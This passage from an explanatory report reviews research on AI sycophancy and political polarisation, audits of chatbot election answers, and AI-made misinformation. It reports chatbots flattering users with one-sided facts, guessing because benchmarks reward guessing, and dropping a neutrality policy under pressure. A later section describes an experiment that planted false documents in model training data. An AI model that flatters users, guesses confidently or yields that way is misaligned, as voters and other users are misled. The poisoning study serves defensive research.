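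Chandra and colleagues then restricted the chatbot to true facts. This reduced the number of spirals but did not eliminate them, and a short calculation with their settings shows why. Only 40% of the facts favour the falsehood, but a chatbot that is always sycophantic can choose the more agreeable of two. If the user states the falsehood, it can therefore support her 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). If she states the truth, it can support her 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²). Once her confidence in the truth drops below about 29%, most of the facts she hears will be misleading, and her confidence will tend to fall further. A user who starts at 50% passes that point after hearing three more misleading facts than accurate ones.

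Warning users also helped. Chandra and colleagues modelled users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and judged from its replies how far to trust it. Far fewer of them spiralled, but when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, they still spiralled more often than users of an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the flattery became easier to notice and the rate fell. A chatbot limited to true facts misled these warned users more than one that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to detect. A rule against false statements, even combined with a warning, would therefore not fully protect people from a sycophantic assistant.

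*The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, from the United Nations University, overstates this result by calling the spiral "structurally guaranteed". Even the most sycophantic chatbot in the simulations misled only about half of its users. The simulated users also have no friends or newspapers, and every fact they hear is new to them. The simulations show that flattery can mislead someone who reasons perfectly from what they are told, but not how often it misleads people who have other sources.

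It is also hard to say where real assistants would fall on the model's scale of sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate of 50% to 70% for leading models, but Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that researchers measure sycophancy in five main ways that are hard to compare. None of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceived the replies as sycophantic.

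### Experiments on political attitudes

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether flattery makes political views more extreme. The preprint reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the methods. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with the ordinary model, some with a version told to validate their views, and some with a version told to question them. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

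The validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Rathje and colleagues report in their abstract that the disagreeable chatbots made attitudes less extreme and less certain. Conlon and Schwardmann more cautiously say that chatbots explicitly instructed to agree or disagree "sometimes" shifted attitudes. They also report that the standard models had no effect. The experiments are therefore evidence that an assistant could polarise people if a company made it flattering enough, but not that the assistants of 2025 did so in a single short conversation.

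To separate the effects of facts and validation, the third experiment used some chatbots that presented facts about the issue and others that only validated or disagreed with the user. One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on extremity and certainty, while validation accounted for people's enjoyment. This suggests that removing compliments from an assistant's answers would do little to stop it polarising people if the facts remained one-sided. People also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Ana and Ben made the same mistake when they took a selection of facts for a fair sample.

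People can also mislead themselves with an assistant's help when politics isn't involved. In one classic psychological task, people try to discover a hidden rule and often test only examples that fit their first guess. Conlon and Schwardmann report that *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) found evidence that using AI can make this tendency worse.

### Thirty decisions

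Conlon and Schwardmann tested a much wider range of choices. They gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30 that included dividing money with a stranger, investing, estimating a tax bill and judging an economic policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away, talked with an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes before deciding, or talked with one told to help them feel confident in their leaning.

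The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. That is almost exactly the five-to-three ratio in Ana and Ben's example. For the more sycophantic chatbot, the share was 77%.

To measure division, Conlon and Schwardmann compared the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions:

change in gap = effect of chatting on those leaning up − effect on those leaning down

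They measured choices in standard deviations, so that they could combine different tasks. "Up" just means the higher option, such as giving the stranger more money:

| Chatbot | Effect on those leaning up | Effect on those leaning down | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.113 | +0.103 | −0.216 |
| More sycophantic | −0.012 | +0.021 | −0.033 |

Without a chatbot, the gap between the two groups was 1.03 standard deviations, so the ordinary chatbot closed about a fifth of it. Extra sycophancy removed most of this benefit, but did not push people further apart than if they had not chatted at all. The −0.033 could easily be due to chance. (The average for the ordinary chatbot is smaller, −0.134, if one measures certainty instead of the choice itself in the three yes-or-no tasks.)

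Few researchers expected this result; 82% of the 249 experts surveyed predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap. In individual tasks, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap with at least marginal statistical significance in ten and widened it in only one, which asked what people would pay for two bags of coffee.

Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something from the chatbot despite its bias. Someone leaning towards an investment has probably already thought of the reasons for it, so a reason against it is more likely to be new. In tasks with a correct answer, participants who used the ordinary chatbot made smaller errors. The gap also narrowed more among people who had misunderstood the task at first, which would make sense if they had more to learn. However, this difference could be due to chance.

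Their data also suggest how much sycophancy it would take to divide people. The share of supporting considerations was about 15 percentage points higher for one chatbot than for the other, and the change in the gap differed by 0.18 standard deviations. If the relationship is linear, a chatbot would start to widen the gap once about 80% of its considerations supported the user. This is a rough extrapolation from two averages, and the threshold could be very different for politics.

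It could plausibly be lower, because people in the experiment were making unfamiliar decisions, while most partisans have already heard and rejected the other side's main arguments about guns or abortion. If Ana had already known all three opposing facts, the five-to-three answer would have moved her from 60% up to 69% instead of down to 50%. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that flattery may do more harm on subjects tied to people's identity. Generalising from tax bills to elections is also risky given the earlier finding, reported in *DeliberationBench*, that conversations with language models spread out Americans' political views.

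### Do models take each user's side on politics?

Agreeable chatbots can push users apart only if they give different users different political answers. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, using pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded words, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The change of wording reversed which side the model took in 16.9% of pairs for seven models that anyone can download, and in 4.2% for three closed commercial models.

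Averaged over all ten models, loaded words moved the answer by 0.74 points on a five-point scale. Assumptions built into a question, such as that immigration strains public services, moved it by 1.14 points, though part of that shift may reflect models agreeing with the assumption itself without changing their position on the policy. When the researchers described the user as liberal or conservative, every model with enough usable answers shifted towards that side.

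These shifts are smaller than the distance between many voters. Suppose one user is at 5 on the scale and another is at 1, and the model gives the first an answer at 3.4 and the second an answer at 2.6. The model has leaned towards each user, but each still gets a more moderate view than their own. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues didn't test how users respond.

An assistant can infer a user's political side from what he says about himself as well as from his opinions. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested these cues separately in 13 models, using 450 policy dilemmas. Some models responded more to the user's stated opinion, and others more to a label describing his political type. When the user gave both an opinion and a label, the models' answers generally shifted by less than the sum of the two separate effects. A developer who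 stopped a model from echoing opinions might therefore find that it still tailored its answers to the user's apparent political group.

Memory of past conversations could make this worse. Researchers at Penn State found that a model mirrored users' political views more when it could accurately infer those views from the context. Most experiments on attitudes use a single conversation with no earlier history, so they may not show the effect of an assistant that can draw on months of a user's messages.

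### What happened on Reddit?

The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 offers a possible test outside the laboratory. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) studied about 6.9 million posts and comments in r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by comparing its vocabulary with the words each party used in Congress. They compared how users' language changed after the release with how it had changed over the same period a year earlier.

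Researchers concluded that ChatGPT increased issue polarisation but made comments less toxic and less hostile. They estimated that liberal authors moved 0.0030 to the left and conservative authors 0.0026 to the right. Comments that a detector classed as AI-written were more likely than others to take the same position as the post they answered.

The conclusion about polarisation looks doubtful once one works out the average for each period from their published estimates. The table shows averages relative to autumn 2021, with positive numbers meaning more conservative language:

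| Authors | September–November 2021 | December 2021–February 2022 | September–November 2022 | December 2022–February 2023 (after ChatGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 0 | +0.0029 | +0.0043 | +0.0042 |
| Conservative | 0 | −0.0029 | −0.0020 | −0.0023 |

Neither group's language changed much when ChatGPT appeared, and the gap between them narrowed very slightly. The large change came a year earlier, when both groups moved towards the centre. The study treats that movement as normal for that time of year, so it counts the absence of a similar movement in 2022 as polarisation.

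But the earlier movement may come from how the researchers sorted authors. They classed people as liberal or conservative by their comments from June to 1 December 2021. Someone with no firm politics who happened to use a few Republican phrases that autumn would count as conservative, and would probably use fewer later. Both groups would then seem to move towards the centre as soon as the sorting period ended, even if nobody had changed their mind. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. It could also explain why the estimated effect appears so suddenly at ChatGPT's release, because the sorting period ended at the same point in the previous year.

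The scoring of authors' politics also raises doubts, because it attributes 3.5 million comments to conservatives and only 2.2 million to liberals in a forum usually regarded as left-leaning. The fall in hostility doesn't depend on that scoring in the same way, but it followed the midterm elections of 8 November 2022, after which political arguments might have cooled anyway. The study is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT divided Reddit's users, and only suggestive evidence that it made them more civil.

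### Agreement from the wrong side

Agreement can also reduce hostility if it comes from an unexpected source. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discuss a political issue of their choice with a chatbot. The chatbot posed as a supporter of the participant's party or the other party, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant.

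Kim and colleagues compared other conversations with those in which a member of the participant's own party agreed with the participant, which they consider the usual kind of political discussion. Affective polarisation averaged 47.5 points before the conversations. Relative to the usual kind, it was 5.3 points lower when a supposed opponent agreed and 3.1 points lower when a supposed ally disagreed. Participants also thought the parties were closer together on the issue, by 9.6 points when the opponent agreed and 4.6 points when the ally disagreed.

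Talking with an opponent who agreed with them mainly made people warmer towards the other party, while talking with an ally who disagreed made them cooler towards their own. Neither kind of conversation detectably changed people's own views on the issue. Almost all the effects had disappeared when people were surveyed again at least four weeks later.

An ordinary assistant doesn't present itself as a Republican or a Democrat, so users learn nothing about the other party's views when it agrees with them. That may be why flattery could make people more certain without making them warmer towards their opponents. Kim and colleagues also found that people were less satisfied with conversations that challenged their expectations. A company that optimised its assistant for satisfaction would tend to avoid such conversations, although it is unclear how much lasting good they would do.

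### How much flattery do people want?

Companies will have little reason to make assistants less sycophantic if users prefer flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found this preference in three experiments with 2,405 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). Participants considered personal conflicts with the help of AI that either affirmed their actions or did not. They rated the affirming replies as better, trusted the affirming AI more and were more inclined to use it again.

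The flattery also affected their judgement. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives. Those who talked with the affirming model felt about 25% more "in the right" than those who talked with the other model, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. If both people in a quarrel received such advice, they would probably find it harder to make up. The same could be true of two political parties, but Cheng and colleagues didn't test that. They also didn't compare the affirming model with no conversation at all, as Conlon and Schwardmann point out.

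Conlon and Schwardmann found that users did not want more flattery. On a five-point scale, participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this difference was only marginally significant.

These results are compatible because the studies compared different amounts of flattery. The affirming model that Cheng and colleagues used for real conflicts endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do, so they compared a normal amount of flattery with less, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared a normal amount with more. People may like roughly the amount they already get, perhaps because companies have adjusted their assistants to suit users. OpenAI quickly withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, which fits this explanation.

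If this is right, competition would limit flattery without removing it, because a company that made its assistant much less sycophantic could lose users. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people consistently chose sycophantic chatbots over ones that challenged them.

The subject matter may also explain part of the difference. Most of the decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment involved real money, so bad advice could cost participants something. People are less likely to find out that advice about a quarrel or an election was bad, so they may tolerate more flattery on those subjects.

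Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the version told to flatter. Sycophancy did not clearly increase among models released since 2024. These results are reassuring about typical first answers to economic questions, but the test didn't cover political questions, long conversations or assistants with memory of their users.

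### The study that would settle it

None of the experiments on attitudes or decisions followed people who used the same assistant for months. Dana Calacci, one of the Penn State researchers, says that the benefits and risks of extended interactions with models that resemble their users are still unknown.

A company could work with independent researchers to randomly assign supporters of both parties to one of four groups for a year:

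- People in one group would use the company's ordinary assistant, with its memory switched on.
- Another group would use the same model, trained to give the strongest arguments on both sides whatever the user seemed to think.
- A third would use a version made somewhat more sycophantic.
- The last would get political information from their usual sources, without an assistant.

Before the study, researchers would ask people which arguments and facts they already knew about several issues. They could then test whether the gap narrowed mainly when the assistants supplied unfamiliar arguments against the user's view. They would also record how often people used each assistant, because a balanced one would do little good if people stopped asking it about politics.

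The study would need about 3,500 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference, the size of effect found when researchers moved hostile posts in X's feed. This assumes that the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party has a standard deviation of 30 points. If ratings before and after the study had a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier ratings would reduce the number needed to about 1,300 per group.

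Researchers would measure the gap between the parties on each issue, their warmth towards each other and the accuracy of their factual beliefs, both at the end and some months later. If users of the ordinary assistant ended up further apart than both the balanced group and the group without an assistant, its sycophancy would be polarising them. If they ended up further apart than the balanced group but closer together than the people who relied on their usual sources without an assistant, the ordinary assistant would still be reducing division, but its sycophancy would be making it less effective.

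## How often do AI assistants get news and elections wrong?

An AI assistant can misinform people without flattering them, for example by giving a voter the wrong deadline from an old web page. Before the American midterms of November 2026, several organisations checked how often chatbots answered election questions wrongly, and found error rates from 0% to almost 40%.

### The election audits

Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a nonprofit that studies democracy, put real voters' questions to seven chatbots. NPR reported that in IFPG's October data, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% had an error that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or out of date on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. If all seven answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged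 about 7%.

Forum AI, whose researchers caught Gemini giving the wrong Pennsylvania deadline, tested eight models and found at least one factual error in almost 40% of answers, according to AFP. When asked why voters should elect Don Davis, a congressman from North Carolina, Claude confused him with someone else and listed "former school superintendent" among his credentials.

Researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a nonpartisan policy institute, questioned chatbots while posing as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories. They found a factual error in 32.5% of answers and a citation problem in 34.7%, according to MundoNow's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026). Yet the centre's Lawrence Norden told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that every chatbot disputed every theory, even after repeated challenges.

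*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, covers 2,400 answers from six models. The researchers asked each model 15 ordinary voter questions and five leading questions based on false or misleading claims for each of ten states, in both English and Spanish.

The lowest error rate comes from the States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections*, which covers two rounds of tests on ChatGPT and Google's AI. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a verifiable error. By early 2026, both rates had fallen to zero.

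Several of these teams sent questions through an *application programming interface* (API), which lets software query a model without the company's app or website.

| Audit | Questions | Models and access | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFPG, October 2026 | How to vote | Seven chatbots, partly through an API | Outdated or inaccurate answer | 13.9% |
| | All election questions | Same | Clear factual error | 5.1% |
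| Forum AI, 2026 | Candidates and voting | Eight models | At least one factual error | Almost 40% |
| Brennan Center, 2026 | Election conspiracy theories | The major chatbots | At least one factual error | 32.5% |
| ISD, June 2026 | Ordinary voter questions in English | Six models, five through an API and Meta's by hand | Outdated or inaccurate answer | 12% |
| | Same | Same | Outdated, inaccurate or incomplete answer | 29% |
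| States United, January–February 2026 | Voter questions in three states | ChatGPT and Google AI, as consumers use them | Verifiable factual error | 0% |

### Why the rates differ so much

Much of the spread could come from counting answers instead of claims. Suppose each factual claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that an answer with n claims contains at least one error is

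1 − 0.98ⁿ

That is about 6% for an answer with three claims and about 40% for one with 25. Two audits could therefore report rates as different as IFPG's 5.1% and Forum AI's 40% even if the models were equally accurate per claim.

The audits also treat omissions differently. de la Fuente and colleagues say that 12% of the English answers could meaningfully mislead voters, but this figure counts only outdated and inaccurate answers. Their coding rules define an incomplete answer as one that could lead a voter to miss a deadline, have a ballot rejected or be turned away. By that definition, the share of answers that could prevent someone from casting a valid vote is closer to 29%.

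Omissions also make ChatGPT's zero errors in the States United Democracy Center test less impressive. ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates for governor 88.9% of the time, and the tools linked to a state election website in fewer than 40% of answers, CyberScoop reported. The sample was also small. If a third of the 402 answers came from ChatGPT, zero errors in 134 answers would still be compatible with a true error rate of about 2%. The test also covered three states, down from six, so the improvement may partly reflect a change in the questions.

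ISD chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or election controversies, where out-of-date answers were most likely, so its results probably overstate the national error rate. The wording of a question also affected the answers. Utah asks postal voters to write four digits of an identification number on their ballot, but officials can check the signature instead if the digits are missing. When ISD asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Only 4 of 36 answers to three broader questions about postal voting mentioned it.

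Forum AI's most alarming figure comes from a May study that asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions on news topics. Their answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90 per cent of the time", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Only about 36% contained a factual error, so most of the other failures must have concerned slant or sources. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, whereas seven analysts at ISD coded the answers to ordinary questions after a language model had flagged possible problems.

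### Was it the product that voters use?

Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active in IFPG's tests, because IFPG had used an API for part of its research. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API with those on the website and found them similar. IFPG made that comparison internally, so outsiders must rely on its account of the results.

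de la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own study. They also found Claude less reliable than ChatGPT, with 64% of English answers accurate and complete for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, compared with 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But this agreement between the audits doesn't answer Anthropic's objection, because both relied on an API.

Meta objected on similar grounds in 2024, when experts rated about half of the election answers from five models as inaccurate, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. One inaccurate answer, from Meta's Llama 2, was that Californians could vote by text message. Meta replied that Llama 2 was for developers and that its public product mostly sent people to official sources, according to CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says*.

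Consumer products don't always do better, though. ISD tested Meta's current model, Muse Spark, by typing questions into the public chatbot, and only 61% of its English answers were accurate and complete. That was the lowest share of the six, but ISD warns against comparing Meta's result directly with the others because it collected Meta's answers differently. Two of the English answers gave the wrong date for election day. A developer could show whether its own consumer product does better by running an audit's questions through both channels and publishing all the answers.

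### Questions about false stories

NewsGuard, which monitors disinformation, asks chatbots about false stories already in circulation. In August 2025 the chatbots repeated the falsehoods 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters*. The rise may be at least partly because chatbots answered more questions, so it doesn't necessarily mean they became worse at telling true from false. NewsGuard also reported that they declined to answer 31% of its questions in 2024 and none in 2025.

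In July 2026, NewsGuard and NPR tested six chatbots on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies. For each story, they asked one neutral question ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

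NPR marked strictly, counting muddled answers as failures. When asked about a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed it to a French magazine that had never published it. Its answer did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. The fall from 35% to about a quarter is not good evidence of improvement, because the questions and the marking differed.

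NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary web searches, using a more lenient standard for both. A chatbot failed only if it didn't challenge the story at all, and a search failed only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often, which matters because many more people see those summaries than ask a chatbot about the news.

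Google objected that such questions are "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. That is a good reason not to treat a quarter as the share of all answers that are false. If one election question in 200 concerned a new false story, and chatbots failed on a quarter of those, only one answer in 800 would fail in this way. But many people ask chatbots about elections to check something they have heard.

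Leading questions also don't always raise failure rates. In ISD's tests, the models refuted the false or misleading claim in 91% of answers to leading questions in English, and affirmed it in 4 of 300. They did much worse on plain questions about how to vote. The leading questions were about well-known controversies, such as voting machines and ballot drop boxes, which journalists have covered for years. A chatbot can find many fact-checks on these topics, but perhaps none on a story published that morning.

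AI assistants also often give flawed answers to ordinary questions about the news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers from four assistants. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common fault, with serious problems in 31% of answers, while 20% had major problems with accuracy. The 45% figure includes sourcing problems as well as inaccuracies, so it is not the share of answers that were false.

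### Old rules

Many of the mistakes ISD's audit found came from outdated information. If Arizona officials can't match the signature on a postal ballot, the voter has five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix the problem. Every model except Gemini gave the old limit of five business days. In Pennsylvania, a court ruled in 2025 that officials can't reject a postal ballot just because the voter misdated the envelope or didn't date it. All six models got this wrong in at least one language.

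When rival companies' models make the same mistake, they most likely found the same outdated page or learned from the same outdated text. Raters' preferences are a less likely cause, since a voter has no reason to prefer business days to calendar days.

Other evidence links errors to how assistants find information. Forum AI attributed more than 70% of the errors in its May study to failures in retrieving information, according to TechRadar's *Según un nuevo estudio, los chatbots con IA se equivocaron*. In ISD's audit, only a third of answers without citations were complete. Models probably wrote most of these uncited answers without searching the web, although they may also have skipped the search more often on certain kinds of question.

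Searching the web doesn't help an assistant if the right page is gone. Norden told Hendrix that many of the broken links in the Brennan Center's tests led to government pages, and that the Trump administration had taken down a lot of those pages. Even when a cited page exists, it may not support the claim. NPR cites research from Washington University in St. Louis in which about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries lacked support from the cited sources.

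Answer quality also depends on the language of the question. In ISD's tests, 71% of English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of Spanish ones. Most of the gap came from missing details, such as a deadline or the option of casting a provisional ballot. Testers also found a gap in 2024, with inaccurate information in 52% of Spanish answers and 43% of English ones, according to Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish*.

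### Rewards for guessing

A model that can't find the current rule could say so, but its training may have taught it to guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models encourage guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of a deadline can expect 0.3 points if it guesses and none if it admits ignorance. Developers who want high scores will therefore favour models that always guess.

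Taking away points for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs k points and the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − k(1 − p)

This is positive only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. That threshold is closer to a voter's interests, since a wrong deadline can keep him from voting, whereas checking with the county takes a few minutes.

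The ISD audit fits this explanation, because models often gave definite answers about rules that were conditional or had recently changed, without warning the user. But an audit of finished models can't show whether a wrong answer was a guess or a confident mistake. A model that has learned an old deadline may assign it a high probability, and penalties for guessing wouldn't stop it from giving that wrong answer.

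Guessing is a case of optimising for a proxy, here a test score rather than approval. Optimising for approval could also encourage guessing if people dislike hearing "I don't know".

### Planted stories

Propagandists can exploit these weaknesses by publishing false stories for assistants to find. The accusation against the Texas Senate candidate, James Talarico, reached users this way. Microsoft said there had been "limited reliable information available at the time of the initial query", according to AFP. Google said its systems had quickly updated to show the latest reporting. Both replies suggest that an assistant is most vulnerable in the hours between a false story's publication and the first fact-check.

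Researchers disagree about how far propagandists have succeeded at *LLM grooming*, which means filling the web with articles so that language models learn from them. The main suspect is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin stories in many languages. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false stories about a third of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) challenged this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. In their tests of four chatbots, only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites. They argued that chatbots use these sites mainly when few reliable sources are available, a gap known as a *data void*.

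The two results needn't conflict, because NewsGuard deliberately asked about stories the network was pushing, which are the most likely to fall into a data void. Later evidence mostly supports the data-void explanation. NPR found that AI answers and search engines linked to state-controlled or state-aligned media at mostly similar rates. It also cites a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools gave more inaccurate information when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce.

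de la Fuente and colleagues say that the citations in their audit showed no evidence of successful manipulation of training data. But citations can only show which pages a model found when it searched. They can't show what it had learned beforehand, so they say little about LLM grooming.

Other evidence suggests that what governments publish can influence models through training. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government in Chinese than in English. The researchers found a similar pattern for other countries with little press freedom. However, a government that controls most of the news in a language can influence models much more easily than a network of websites competing with the free press in English.

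### An experiment with false training documents

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested what a model does with a falsehood it has learned. They trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each false capital, and trained matching copies on the true capitals. When tested directly, the models trained on false capitals favoured the false answer 96% to 100% of the time.

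They then used the models' knowledge in a guessing game. A fixed rule picked a country's capital from eight cities, using only the model's answers to seven true-or-false questions about groups of four cities. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the matching copies. But it picked the correct capital 3.3 to 26.4 points less often, because the models' confused answers often led to a third city. Asking a model directly can therefore overstate how often it will act on a falsehood and miss other damage.

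Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people faced legal action of various kinds, and police had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. After training on the posts, a model asserted the arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. Ten of the twelve prompts didn't mention arson, but they produced 13 of the 15 assertions.

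The models often repeated the story without the false figure of 183. They also learned it from posts that gave the correct figure, 24, but used the misleading wording about arrests. A fact-checker who tested only for the number 183 could therefore miss much of the misinformation.

The experiment shows that planted documents can make a model repeat a false claim without a special phrase to trigger it, but it doesn't show that the Pravda network has done this. The posts made up 1.76% of the text in this stage of training, a far larger share than a propagandist could hope for in a commercial model's training data. The results also varied a lot by chance. After three training runs on the same false posts, the models repeated the claim in 5, 2 and 8 of 12 answers.

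### How much comes from seeking approval?

Assistants seldom agree with users who believe familiar falsehoods, which suggests that a tendency to please users is not the main reason they get elections wrong. The models in ISD's tests affirmed false or misleading claims in 1% of English answers and 2% of Spanish ones, and the chatbots in the Brennan Center's tests did not change their answers under repeated pressure. Norden told Hendrix that these chatbots often praised users for their patriotism while giving them the facts, so users who were flattered still got the truth about the main claim.

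Chatbots do yield to pressure on other matters, such as recommending candidates. NPR asked five of them for recommendations, and all declined at first. When reporters said they were in a hurry, all but Gemini gave liberal and conservative users lists of candidates to match their politics. These four failed to keep to a policy of neutrality, but their lists could still be accurate.

Most errors in these audits therefore look like ordinary inaccuracy, caused by outdated pages, missing information and guesses. Better-informed raters would not have taught the models Arizona's new deadline if the rule changed after training.

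Training on human approval could still contribute to errors in ways the audits weren't designed to detect. Raters who like long, authoritative answers would teach a model to make more claims and hedge less. If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, going from 10 claims to 20 would raise the share of answers with an error from 18% to 33%. According to The Straits Times, Forum AI noticed in its May study that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to contain buried errors. Training that rewarded polish over accuracy would produce this pattern, but it could also just mean that longer answers look more professional.

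Auditors could also test for sycophancy by asking each question with and without a hint of the user's belief. The questions should include obscure local rules as well as famous conspiracy theories, because an assistant trained on many fact-checks about rigged voting machines may still defer to a user who is wrong about a county's election deadline.

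## How much AI-made misinformation circulates, and does it change minds?

An assistant's mistakes mostly stay in private conversations, but people also use AI to make false articles, pictures and videos for the public. Judging the harm requires separate estimates of how much of this material people produce, how much of it others see, how much they believe, and how much it changes what they do.

A large increase in AI-made misinformation can have very little effect on what people believe or how they vote. Suppose an operator uses AI to publish 1,000 articles, instead of 100, claiming that the mayor of an invented city hid the crime figures. Search engines and feeds show people almost none of them, so the number of residents who see at least one rises only from 5,000 to 6,000. Of the extra 1,000 readers, 100 believe the story, but 90 of those already thought the mayor was crooked. The 900 extra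 articles have therefore changed ten people's minds and perhaps one vote.

Researchers know much more about the early quantities than the later ones:

| Quantity | What researchers count | How well they know it |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Websites, pages and advertisements made with AI | Fairly well for AI-written text, poorly for falsehoods |
| Exposure | Views, search rankings, posts that users flag | Well for some individual posts, poorly for the public as a whole |
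| Belief | Agreement after reading an article in a survey | Well for a few articles, largely a guess outside surveys |
| Behaviour | Votes | Mostly a guess |

### What people make

NewsGuard keeps a list of "AI content farms", websites that look like news outlets but publish AI-written articles with little human oversight. Its analysts found 49 in April 2023, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites*. By March 2026 the list had 3,006 sites in 16 languages, according to Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues in NewsGuard's *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*. The list had more than doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month, according to The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information*.

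That is a 61-fold increase in three years, but some of it comes from better searching. In 2023 the analysts looked for phrases that chatbots commonly produce. Now detection software flags sites and analysts remove the false positives. A site gets on the list if AI writes much of its content, people hardly check it, readers could mistake it for human work and the site doesn't disclose the AI, even if nothing it publishes is false. NewsGuard says such sites often originate false claims, but the count doesn't show how many.

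Estimates for the whole web vary more. The marketing agency Graphite found that about half of new articles, blog posts and lists were written mainly by AI, a share that has held steady for more than a year, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). Pew found signs of AI writing or editing on 10% of the pages it sampled, but on 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release, according to Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*.

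Much of this disagreement comes from counting different pages. Pew's 10% includes pages older than ChatGPT. Its 35% covers all pages dated since November 2022, including the early months when few people wrote with AI, whereas Graphite's estimate of half is for recent articles.

Detectors also make mistakes. Graphite ran three of them on 15,700 articles published before ChatGPT, and they wrongly flagged 1.4% to 1.8%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) argues that a detector's score is a noisy measurement and shouldn't serve as a label. It mentions a standard correction, which amounts to

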